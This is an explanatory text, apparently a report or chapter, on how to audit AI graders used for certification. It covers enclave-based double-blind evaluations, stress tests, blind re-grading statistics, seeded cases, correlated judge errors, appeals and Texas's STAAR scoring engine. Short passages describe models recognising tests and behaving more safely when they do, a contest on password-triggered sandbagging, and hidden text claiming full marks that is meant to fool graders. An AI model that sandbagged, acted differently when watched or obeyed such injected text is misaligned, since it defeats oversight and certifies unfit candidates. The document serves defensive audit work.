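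When MLCommons tests a model that runs on its developer's server, it has to send each hidden prompt to that server. The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but few developers will share them because they are so valuable. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a third option with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons, the non-profit OpenMined and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it double-blind because the evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the prompts.

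The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data even while working on it, so that the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the test code.
2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. That party can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
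3. Both ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and check that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the prompts to practise with.
5. Each uploads its real material and may hide parts of its code that are trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the code that the other has left visible, with proof that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out. Each then approves the run.
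7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever parties they chose beforehand.

AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's institute then tested the same model with its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only a public model and public questions. The 2026 pilot was a more serious test because both the model and the prompts were private.

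The protection still had gaps. The team could not replace all of Google's proprietary code in time, so some of it escaped both inspection and the check for approved operations, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, however, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, and its own services signed and verified the fingerprint. An evaluator who distrusted Google would therefore have more reason to worry than one who used a neutral cloud.

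Even perfect secrecy would not show that the test is valid, because an enclave can protect a badly chosen set of prompts as well as a good one. The pilot also provides no evidence about the accuracy of MLCommons' ensemble or any other AI grader, since AVERI's staff judged the outputs of the AILuminate test and the technical report gives no scores. The model in the enclave may also differ from the product people use, which can have extra filters or instructions. MLCommons treats a model with any such change as a different system.

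The same method could protect the answers in an audit of a grader. The operator would upload the grader, the auditor would upload the sealed answers, and the operator would learn the error rates without seeing the answers. The auditor could reuse the answers next year. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this idea to AI that assesses public grant applications. It cites a Microsoft service that lets outsiders verify which versions of the model, software and system prompt are approved to run. For the medicines exam, a similar record could help the auditor confirm that the version under test is 2.4.

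An operator that rents its model would need the supplier to take part. Trask and colleagues also found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did. A small exam scheme would probably do better to pay for new answers each year and save enclaves for cases that are very expensive or dangerous to disclose.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

A sealed set measures how often a grader is wrong. To help find out why, an auditor can change something that shouldn't affect the grade, such as an answer's length, layout or wording, and send both versions to the grader. These stress tests take little extra work because the experts don't have to grade the new versions, although someone must confirm that the meaning hasn't changed.

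The auditor also has to send each answer twice unchanged, since some graders give different results for identical answers. If 6% of 200 answers near the pass mark get a different result on the second run, and 7% do after the auditor adds blank lines, the layout has made little difference. If lengthening the answers turns 15 fails into passes and only 3 passes into fails, the grader probably rewards length. The auditor should count changed results rather than average the changes in score.

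If a grader compares two answers or scores several together, the auditor should also change the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight AI judges, includes this test and one that varies how finely the rating scale is divided. It also examines what happens when the scoring software can't read a judge's reply.

RAND has released free software that generates stress tests for AI judges. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it to test four judges on student essays (PERSUADE) and on three sets of safety cases, including harmful content (HarmBench) and security-related misuse (FORTRESS). For most of the tests, one model rewrote the material, a second checked it and a person reviewed it. The table shows how often, on average, the judges gave the expected verdict.

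| Change | Essays | Harmful content | Security misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout, three tests | 35–52.5% | 50–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65% |
| Meaning reversed | Not tested | 63.3% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout caused more trouble than changes in wording, except on FORTRESS. The top row gives a reason to doubt this for the essays, because the judges did about as badly when nothing had changed. Much of the trouble there may come from general inconsistency, or from the difficulty of matching an exact score on a six-point scale. Dev and colleagues also took only ten cases from each of these three collections, so a single case could move a judge's result by ten percentage points.

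The failures on reversed meaning are more worrying for certification. A reliable grader should change its verdict when someone turns a safe reply into a dangerous one, but on FORTRESS the judges gave the expected verdict only half the time. Some of those failures could come from the test itself, if the rewriting model didn't make a reply clearly bad. In the fourth collection, AgentHarm, which contains records of AI agents at work, people had to correct 14 of the 16 records that a model had edited to break the rules, because the model's safety training had interfered with the edits.

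After those corrections, the judges made these mistakes:

| Judge | Rule-breaking records passed | Acceptable records failed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 81% |

Gemini and Claude were right equally often, but Claude passed more than twice as many rule-breaking records. The best panel of three judges did no better than GPT-4o alone. An operator that uses a panel should measure how often its members are wrong on the same records. These models are now old, so the method is more useful to an auditor than the scores.

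Some applicants will try to mislead the grader, for example with hidden text stating that the answer has already earned full marks. Nagl also lists padding, copying out the facts of the case and citing fake authorities. The auditor can add each kind of material to answers that should fail and check whether the grader passes them.

An ordinary error rate understates the danger of tricks that fool the grader, because applicants can repeat and share them. If a trick works in 2% of attempts, a candidate who tries it ten times has about an 18% chance of success. Someone who finds one that works nearly every time can sell it. The auditor should treat any trick that works repeatedly as a fault the operator must fix before issuing more certificates, and should give its exact wording only to the operator.

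### When the applicant recognises the test

An AI model can still detect that it is being tested when the prompts are secret, because even inside an enclave it has to process each prompt to answer it. AILuminate's prompts are artificial and arrive one at a time with no surrounding conversation, so a model might well distinguish them from real use. If it behaves more safely when it detects a test, its grade will overstate how safe it is in real use. The pilot's technical report describes no check for this. Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own test environment, but a model can recognise a test and adapt its answers without any tampering.

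A model may also sandbag, meaning that it does worse than it can, for instance to hide an ability that would bring restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute staged a contest to study this. One team trained five models, some to underperform on evaluations and others as decoys, and a second team tried ten methods of detecting the underperformers. The contest can help compare detection methods, but it can't show how often ordinary models sandbag, because the first team built in the behaviour with a kind of password.

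An auditor can at least check how recognisable a test is. If another model can tell 200 test prompts from 200 real ones almost perfectly, the model under test may be able to do so too. The auditor can also put the test's dangerous requests into realistic conversations. Suppose the violation rate rises from 0.5% for the bare prompts to 2% in conversation. The model may have recognised the bare prompts as a test, or the conversations may have made the dangerous requests harder to spot. In either case, relying parties should give more weight to the 2%, because the conversations are closer to how people will use the model.

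Human candidates always know they are sitting an exam, which is one reason the scoping sheet for the medicines exam leaves out how people behave in a patient's home.

An operator can also tell when its grader is being tested. If 1,050 answers arrive in one afternoon through a test connection, the operator could send them to a better model or have staff correct the scores. Even an honest operator's engineers may watch the system more closely that day. The auditor can make the test harder to spot by spreading the answers over several weeks, and can check whether the grader does equally well on real candidates' answers.

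## Re-grading real decisions blind

In blind re-grading, an auditor picks a sample of answers that the operator has already graded, experts grade them again without seeing the first grade, and the auditor compares the two grades. The operator can't give special treatment to an answer that it graded three months before the auditor picked it. The method also uses real candidates' answers from ordinary days, which a sealed test can only imitate.

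The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor gets a list of every decision in the period and checks it against the certificate register and payment records, in case any are missing.
2. Once the period is over, the auditor draws a random sample by computer and records the settings, so that someone else can repeat the draw.
3. A person who won't be grading removes the AI grade, any staff override and the candidate's name.
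4. Experts grade each answer by the reference procedure.
5. The auditor matches the experts' decisions with the operator's and counts the false passes and false fails.

For the medicines exam, the auditor would do the last step twice, once with the grader's own results and once with the final decisions after staff review, because the scoping sheet requires both.

Auditors can easily draw the sample badly. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes a blind check of 10% of an AI judge's verdicts that used the first rows of each file instead of a random sample. One file was sorted by category, so the check covered only one of its categories and missed the ones that ranked highest in the final results. An auditor who took the first 500 decisions of the year, all from January, would miss every change the operator made after that month.

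### A worked example

Suppose a scheme certifies restaurant managers in food hygiene and makes 10,000 decisions a year. An auditor draws 500 at random, and the experts judge 450 of the candidates fit and 50 unfit.

| | Fit | Unfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 441 | 10 | 451 |
| Grader failed | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The grader and the experts agreed on 481 of the 500 cases, or 96.2%. But the grader passed 10 of the 50 unfit candidates, a false-pass rate of 20%. It failed 9 of the 450 fit ones, or 2%. Of the 451 certificates, 10 went to unfit candidates, a wrong-certificate share of 2.2%.

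The agreement rate is more certain than the false-pass rate because it uses all 500 cases. Its 95% interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well) runs from 94% to 98%. The false-pass rate uses only the 50 unfit cases, so its interval runs from about 11% to 33%. If the contract sets a ceiling of 10% on the false-pass rate, the auditor can report that the grader exceeded it. If the ceiling is 15%, the auditor has to report that there is too little evidence to tell, even though the measured rate is 20%.

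### What a strong claim costs

In the sealed test, correctly failing 59 unfit answers in a row was enough to support the claim that the grader's false-pass rate was below 5%. Showing a lower rate takes a longer run. If a grader's true false-pass rate is p, the chance that it correctly fails n unfit candidates in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a run of n unfit cases with no false passes, an auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

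The table shows what this means when 10% of candidates are unfit and each case takes 20 minutes of expert time:

| Claim: false-pass rate is below | Unfit cases, all correctly failed | Random decisions to re-grade | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300 | 100 |
| 5% | 60 | 600 | 200 |
| 1% | 300 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

The food hygiene scheme would need three years of decisions to support the last claim this way. A sample of 300 with a single false pass would not support even the 1% claim, because the bound rises to about 1.6%.

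Finding no false passes in a small audit can also distract auditors from false fails. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people re-graded 60 answers without seeing an AI judge's verdicts. The judge had passed none of the 34 wrong answers, which by the 3/n rule shows only that its false-pass rate is below about 9%. But it had failed 10 of the 26 correct answers because they used a paraphrase, another name for the same thing or an equivalent unit.

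### Choosing which decisions to re-grade

With a simple random sample, the experts spend most of their time on candidates who are plainly fit. An auditor can instead use stratified sampling, which means dividing the decisions into groups, drawing at random within each group, and weighting the results by the groups' real sizes.

Auditors can divide the decisions by the grader's own verdict. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on healthcare paperwork, took 30 tasks that an AI judge had passed and 30 that it had failed. Two of four human reviewers assessed each task without seeing the verdict, and 112 of their 120 reviews (93.3%) agreed with the judge. An equal split lets auditors check both kinds of verdict, but they can't read the error rates directly from it.

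Suppose an operator issued 9,000 passes and 1,000 fails, and the auditor re-grades 250 of each. The experts find that 5 of the passes were wrong and 200 of the fails were right. Each sampled pass represents 36 passes and each sampled fail represents 4 fails, so the auditor estimates 180 false passes and 800 correct fails overall. The false-pass rate, the share of unfit candidates who passed, is therefore about 180 out of 980, or 18.4%. Without this weighting, it would appear to be 5 out of 205, or 2.4%.

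The split between passes and fails also affects what the auditor learns. Re-grading more fails gives a better estimate of how many qualified candidates were wrongly failed, but it hardly improves the estimate of false passes, which can only be found by re-grading passes. An auditor working for relying parties should therefore spend most of the experts' time on passes.

Measuring agreement separately for each type of case can reveal a weakness that the average hides. In *ATOD* (2026), an evaluation of AI assistants that carry out tasks in conversation, one author reviewed 2,880 decisions by AI judges and agreed with 94.0% of them. Agreement was only 81.6% on the 190 decisions about whether an assistant's unprompted help was beneficial, but there were too few of these to change the average much.

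Near-threshold sampling takes extra cases from just above and below the pass mark. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 decisions are within five points of the mark and 15% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. An hour of expert time spent near the mark then finds 15 times as many errors as an hour spent on the rest. But 90 of the 240 wrong decisions are further from the mark, and they may include the worst ones, such as a fluent answer that scored 85 despite recommending a fatal dose.

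*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly estimates which of an AI judge's verdicts people would agree with, and sends the uncertain ones to human reviewers. This is a sensible way for an operator to correct mistakes, but to estimate an error rate, an auditor also needs a random sample of the verdicts that look certain.

When the number of human checks is fixed, using more of them on a small group can make the estimate of overall accuracy worse. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its overall accuracy from 200 human checks. The estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they divided the checks equally among the groups, compared with 2.5 when they divided them in proportion to group size. An auditor who wants both a reliable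 overall rate and a close look at cases near the pass mark should draw the random sample first, then add extra cases near the pass mark.

### Seeded cases

Exam boards in England have long used another method to check human examiners. According to the guide *Marking and moderation*, senior examiners select real responses and agree on a definitive mark and a tolerance for each. The boards then slip these "seeds" into an examiner's work without the examiner knowing when, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). The examiner's mark for a seed doesn't count towards the candidate's result. An examiner who strays outside the tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts* sets eight seeds for each question.

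For long essays, boards sometimes use blind re-grading instead. Ofqual's *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) describes software that sends some essays to a second examiner, who doesn't see the first mark. If the two marks differ by more than the tolerance, a third examiner decides.

Seeds can measure a whole marking system as well as individual examiners. Dickens reports in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds* that nearly half of English literature pupils did not get the definitive grade on a particular paper. To ensure such figures reflect real marking, the regulator instructs boards in *Quality of marking* to submit only data from live monitoring and leave out practice scripts. An auditor of an AI grader should likewise exclude the operator's practice runs, because they may use different settings from live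 grading.

An exam board runs its own seeds, but in an audit the auditor has to control them because the operator is being checked. Each seeded case must arrive as an ordinary application, with a plausible name, an account and a fee. Someone outside the operator's grading team has to know which cases are seeds, so that fictitious people aren't added to the public register. The auditor also needs many different seeds, because software can spot repeated text more easily than a human examiner can.

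Seeds can supply the unfit cases that a random sample lacks. In the food hygiene scheme, 300 unfit seeds a year would be about six a week among about 190 real applications. Grading them would take 100 expert hours, while finding as many unfit candidates by random draw would take 1,000. Seeds also go through the whole process, including the identity check and any staff review.

But seeds test only the mistakes the auditor thought of. If the grader passes 1% of the unfit seeds but 20% of the unfit candidates in a random sample, the seeds were probably too easy. The auditor therefore still needs a random sample of real decisions, even if it is small.

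### Correcting the pass rate

An operator always knows its pass rate, but the passes include some unfit candidates and leave out some fit ones. An auditor can combine the pass rate with the error rates from an audit to estimate the share of candidates who were actually fit. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let q be the overall pass rate, s the pass rate among fit candidates and f the false-pass rate. The passes come from both groups, so

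q = s × (share fit) + f × (1 − share fit)

and therefore

share fit = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the food hygiene audit, s was 0.98 and f was 0.20. If the pass rate drops to 82.4% the next year, the share of fit candidates is (0.824 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20), or 80%. So 2,000 of the 10,000 candidates were unfit, twice as many as before, and the grader passed about 400 of them. The auditor can then calculate that the wrong-certificate share has risen from 2.2% to 4.9% without asking the experts to grade any new cases.

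The result is only as precise as the error rates. Choi and colleagues give a formula for its variance, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty:

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/M + (share fit)² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − share fit)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Here M is the number of AI decisions, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of fit and unfit cases that experts graded. In this example, the 80% has a margin of about 3.3 points either way. Three quarters of the variance comes from having only 50 unfit cases, so even an unlimited number of AI decisions would only shrink the margin to about 3.1 points.

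The correction fails if the grader can barely distinguish fit from unfit candidates. When s equals f, the pass rate is the same whoever applies, and the formula divides by zero. When s and f are close, the formula magnifies small errors. If s is 0.98 and f is 0.90, an error of one percentage point in q would move the answer by 12.5 points.

A more likely problem is that the error rates no longer apply. Suppose the extra unfit candidates in the second year are close to the pass mark, so the grader's true false-pass rate rises from 20% to 30%. The pass rate would be 84.4%, and an auditor who still used 20% would conclude that about 350 certificates were wrong, when the real number was 600. The auditor couldn't detect this mistake from the operator's logs alone, so the experts need to re-grade at least a small new sample whenever the candidates or the grader may have changed.

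The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If q is 15% and f is supposedly 20%, the share of fit candidates comes out negative. With large samples, a negative share suggests that one of the rates is wrong, and the auditor should investigate instead of rounding the answer up to zero.

### Testing a claim with an imperfect judge

A buyer may only need to know whether an error rate is below a ceiling. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this, intended for certifying language models, that combines a few expert grades with many AI grades. The test starts from the assumption that the model is unacceptable, and the model is certified only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. An unacceptable model should therefore pass no more than about 5% of the time.

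Suppose a model qualifies if fewer than 10% of its replies are bad. Experts grade 500 replies and find 50 bad ones. The AI grader flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The auditor then runs the AI grader on 10,000 more replies.

A model exactly at the 10% ceiling would have 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 13.5%, of its replies flagged. So the auditor should compare the AI grader's count with 13.5%, not 10%. The threshold must also be lower than that to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. If a is the ceiling, d the share of bad replies that the grader flags, w the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, and t the expected 13.5%, the threshold is

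t − 1.645 × √[t(1 − t)/N + a² × d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × w(1 − w)/n₀]

where N is the 10,000 replies, n₁ the 50 bad ones that experts graded and n₀ the 450 good ones. This comes to 11.7%. If the AI grader flags 11% of the replies, the model gets its certificate. If it flags 12.5%, the best estimate is that 8.8% of the replies are bad, but the model still fails because the evidence isn't strong enough.

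The AI grader adds almost nothing in this example. A threshold of 11.7% of replies flagged corresponds to an estimate of 7.9% bad replies. If the auditor had used only the 500 expert grades, the threshold would have been 7.8%. The 10,000 AI grades would make a real difference if the grader wrongly flagged only 1% of good replies, because a model could then qualify with an estimate of up to 8.8%.

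Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test beats expert grades alone. Graders that catch most bad replies and rarely flag good ones are more likely to meet it. They also measure the "Oracle Gap", the power the test loses because nobody knows the grader's error rates exactly. In the example, knowing those rates would raise the test's power from 7.9% to 9.3%. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference, another method of combining human and AI grades, was usually better at certifying good models. They prefer their own test because it shows how the grader goes wrong.

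Their guarantee is also only approximate, though its error shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the expert sample is tiny, and suggest exact statistical bounds for those cases. False passes are rare in any good certification scheme, so an auditor will often need the exact bounds. The auditor must also choose the AI judge and measure its error rates on different data, for the same reason that an operator shouldn't validate a prompt on the answers used to adjust it.

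### Why the grader and the experts disagree

Error rates don't show whether a grader is harsh with everyone, harsh with some candidates or just erratic. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, propose a statistical model that separates these possibilities. For a pass-or-fail exam, a simple version would be

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader + candidate group + (grader × group) + case

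The "grader" term shows whether the AI is generally harsher than the experts. The "group" term shows whether the experts and the AI both pass one group more often. The "case" term accounts for differences in answer quality. The interaction term, which combines "grader" and "group", shows whether the AI treats a group differently than the experts do.

Suppose the experts pass 80% of both fluent and second-language candidates, while the AI grader passes 80% of the fluent candidates but only 70% of the second-language ones. A second-language candidate's odds of passing are then 4 to 1 with the experts and about 2.3 to 1 with the AI. The interaction is the difference between the logarithms of those odds, about −0.54. The method also gives a range of plausible values for each term, so the auditor can tell whether a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

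Dubois and colleagues simulate a researcher and an AI grader scoring the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. A statistical model shows that the AI marks lower, and the plausible range for the difference excludes zero. They then extend the model to test whether an AI judge favours its own writing or longer answers, and whether particular graders disagree on particular questions. With several graders and questions, the model can separate consistent bias from random noise, which an agreement score can't do.

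The model treats the human as another grader, so it measures how their grades differ, not whose are right. The auditor has to determine that using the reference procedure. The model's terms are on an abstract scale that most buyers won't understand, so the auditor should convert them back into false-pass and false-fail rates. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* recommends checking a grader on the specific task it will be used for, and links to free software for fitting the model.

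### Two audits of AI graders

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, used AI judges to evaluate a system that helps researchers analyse brain scans. They checked a random 20% of the judges' results by hand and confirmed 261 of the 272, or 96%.

All 11 disagreements were among the 245 items about whether a source supported a claim. In nine of them, the judge had called a source irrelevant when the reviewer thought it gave partial support. None of those nine would have changed a result, because only full support counted as a pass. Chen and colleagues conclude that the judges were too strict, but the one disagreement that would have changed a result was a false pass, in which the judge had accepted a source as full support and the reviewer considered it partial.

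Chen and colleagues describe the reviewer as checking each item against the AI's recorded verdict rather than grading it from scratch, so a blind check might have found more disagreements. The other two groups were also very small. The reviewer confirmed all 12 verdicts about whether the system chose the right tool, but finding no errors in 12 verdicts can't rule out an error rate as high as 22%.

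The second audit was blind and found a much bigger problem. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) built an exam in which one AI agent questions a student in a chat while another tracks the grade. Before launch, they tested it on simulated students, including some that tried to cheat, and it passed all 619 automated checks. They then used it in a university course with 11 students, whose marks didn't depend on it. The instructor reviewed none of the transcripts during the term.

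Afterwards, a model from a different company graded the transcripts without seeing the original grades. On a four-level scale, it matched only 35% of the 40 grades exactly and 80% to within one level. The original grader had awarded the top grade 20 times, while the second model awarded it twice.

To check whether the choice of model explained the difference, Challen and Zilles had the original model grade the finished transcripts too. The two models matched exactly on 65% of the grades and differed by more than one level on only one transcript, while each matched the original grades only about a third of the time. The problem was the original grading process, which updated the grade after each message and seems to have given students too much credit for points that the interviewer's questions had drawn out of them.

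Challen and Zilles also graded ten of the transcripts themselves, independently and blind. They gave the same grade on six, while the two AI re-grades agreed on seven. On one transcript, one author gave the top grade and the other the second lowest, partly because they combined the topic marks differently. They accept that ten cases are too few to settle which grades were right. Many of the changes were from the top grade to the next one down, which wouldn't affect a certificate if both grades count as a pass.

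The audit still led Challen and Zilles to test the grader with a simulated student who knows everything but reveals only one fact per question. The original grader gave this student the top grade, while a fresh reading of the whole transcript gave the second lowest. None of the 619 checks had covered such a student.

### Can a second AI do the re-grading?

The chat exam shows that a second AI can expose a serious fault for very little money. But operators still need experts when a second AI agrees with their grader, because the two often make the same mistakes rather than unrelated ones.

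Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

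Kohli estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise that above about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel.

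Re-grading with a different kind of model doesn't necessarily reveal a grader's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident mistakes, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made the same mistakes.

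Some of these "shared errors" may be faults in the human labels or the instructions. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of Kohli's questions. Rao and Callison-Burch note that human raters may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the models. But that explanation doesn't work for questions with one right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, because the judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. Sharing this kind of mistake is especially harmful in certification, because it leads to false passes that neither grader notices.

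In the food hygiene scheme, the grader passed 8,820 fit candidates and 200 unfit ones. Suppose a second AI re-grades the candidates with the same error rates, so it also passes 98% of all fit candidates and 20% of all unfit ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, it would fail 160 of the 200 unfit candidates the first grader passed. If it repeated 90% of those wrong passes, it would fail only 20.

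The correction formula gives a wrong answer if the auditor uses the second AI's general false-pass rate of 20%, because that rate doesn't apply to people the first grader has already passed. Among those people, the rate is 90%. Using 20%, the formula gives about 20 wrong certificates instead of 200. Even with the 90% rate, s and f are so close that the result is hardly usable.

A second AI may not save much expert time, since experts still have to measure its error rates. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs. For 50 of them, calibrating the AI judge would have taken at least as many human checks as having people check a random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as the random sample. These estimates also left out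 the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate the judge.

A safer use for the second AI is to sort cases for the experts. Suppose it repeats 90% of the first grader's false passes and flags 196 of the 9,020 certificates, of which 20 are really wrong. The experts re-grade all 196, plus a random 400 of the remaining 8,824. They find 8 wrong certificates among the 400, which scales up to about 176. Adding the 20 gives an estimated total of 196 wrong certificates, close to the true figure of 200, whereas checking only the flagged certificates would have found 20.

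## Using appeals as a check on the grader

An appeal starts with someone who has looked closely at one result and thinks it's wrong. The appeal can correct that result and also reveal a fault that affects people who never appealed. Suppose the AI grader for the medicines exam accepts "paracetamol" but marks its American name, "acetaminophen", as an error. Twelve candidates appeal and get their points back. The operator should then search its logs for everyone else who wrote "acetaminophen", because most of them will have accepted the wrong grade.

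Candidates' appeals reveal false fails but hardly any false passes, so the operator should also let employers and others who rely on a certificate challenge it. For example, a care agency that has watched a certified worker misread a medicines chart has evidence that the exam logs don't contain.

### Designing the appeal

Candidates should be able to file their own appeals, because a school or employer that files on their behalf will favour the cases that benefit it. A fee discourages hopeless appeals, but it also excludes candidates who can't afford it. In the medicines exam, a wrong fail costs a candidate about $400. If the operator charges a $50 fee and refunds it after a successful appeal, appealing is worthwhile for a candidate who can risk $50 and has more than about an 11% chance of success.

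Candidates can't judge whether an appeal is likely to succeed without the marks and reasons for each question, so the deadline for appealing should run from the day they receive them. The operator also needs a deadline for deciding appeals, since a correction helps little once the employer has hired someone else.

The person who decides an appeal should grade the answer without seeing the first grade. Ideally, the operator mixes appealed answers with ordinary ones so that this person can't tell which candidates have appealed.

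It is harder to decide whether an appeal can lower a score. The risk of losing marks puts off candidates with a good case, but if scores can only rise, random differences between graders always help the person who appeals. In a pass-or-fail exam, a lower score makes no difference to someone who has already failed. At a pass mark of 70, the medicines exam fails 800 fit candidates and 1,900 unfit ones. Suppose 1,000 of them appeal, about 300 fit and 700 unfit, and the expert who decides misjudges 10% of each group. The appeals would pass 270 fit candidates and 70 unfit ones, so about 21% of the certificates issued on appeal would go to unfit candidates, compared with 1.4% of the others.

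If two experts had to agree before a candidate passed, only about 7 unfit candidates would get through, assuming the experts' mistakes were unrelated. But 57 fit candidates would lose their appeals instead of 30.

An operator that promises never to lower a score on appeal can still record what the new grade would have been. The auditor can then count both increases and decreases.

### How Texas scores its essays

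Texas has tried many of these options on a large scale. More than 3.2 million students took the reading part of the state's STAAR exams in spring 2026, according to KSAT, a San Antonio television station. The results can affect whether a student graduates or has to take remedial classes. They also count toward the A-to-F rating of every public school and district, and several years of poor ratings can lead the state to replace a district's elected school board.

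The Texas Education Agency began using a scoring engine, the older kind of AI grader, in December 2023, after a test redesign added many more written answers. The agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how an engine scores every answer and people then rescore some of them: a random tenth, answers that look unusual, and those the engine scored with least confidence. The human scores replace the engine's. People scored about 28% of the 9.7 million reading answers that spring, without seeing the engine's scores.

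Zeros on the writing questions spiked in the first computer-scored round, in December 2023. The agency pointed to causes other than the computer scoring, including the many students who were retaking the exam. The scoring rules can also produce zeros. In spring 2024, an essay got an automatic zero if it had eight words or fewer, or if 80% of it was copied from the passage, question or directions. Together with blank answers, refusals and similar cases, these rules led to zeros on about 10% of all essays and 16% of third graders' essays.

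Most of these automatic zeros were probably deserved. But the engine applied its rules before the agency drew the random tenth for routine human checks, so those checks left the zeros out. A rescore request was therefore one of the few ways to discover a faulty rule.

### From 2,758 requests to 64,489

Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), a parent who doubts a score has to go through the school district, whose staff submit a request for a person to rescore the answer. The score can't go down, and the district pays $50 per test only if the score stays the same.

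Families may have little time to decide whether to appeal. For the December 2025 exams, the Texas Education Agency accepted requests from 15 to 29 January. It promised to post results to the family portal by 28 January, which could have left parents one day to submit one. The agency offered no results for individual questions.

| Spring exams | Rescore requests for reading | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
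| 2024 | 2,758 | No statewide figure |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 |

The districts base their case on how often their requests succeed. According to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted in 2025 received higher scores. In 2026, 34% of more than 5,100 did. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 scores rose in 2025, and seven students went from failing English to passing, which let one of them stay in a basketball class instead of taking remedial English.

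The third-grade results looked much worse. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% of the scores rose, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted got higher scores.

The agency replies that writing scores naturally vary, that districts mostly submit tests whose scores they expect to rise, and that people originally scored some of the corrected answers. It also says that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to greater awareness of the process as superintendents and the media talk about it.

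Five districts sued in 2024 to stop that year's school ratings, partly because they doubted the automated scoring engine, and 28 more joined them. The state won in the Fifteenth Court of Appeals (*Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*, 2025). Its testing experts had supported automated scoring, while the districts had offered no expert evidence against it. The court also reasoned that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

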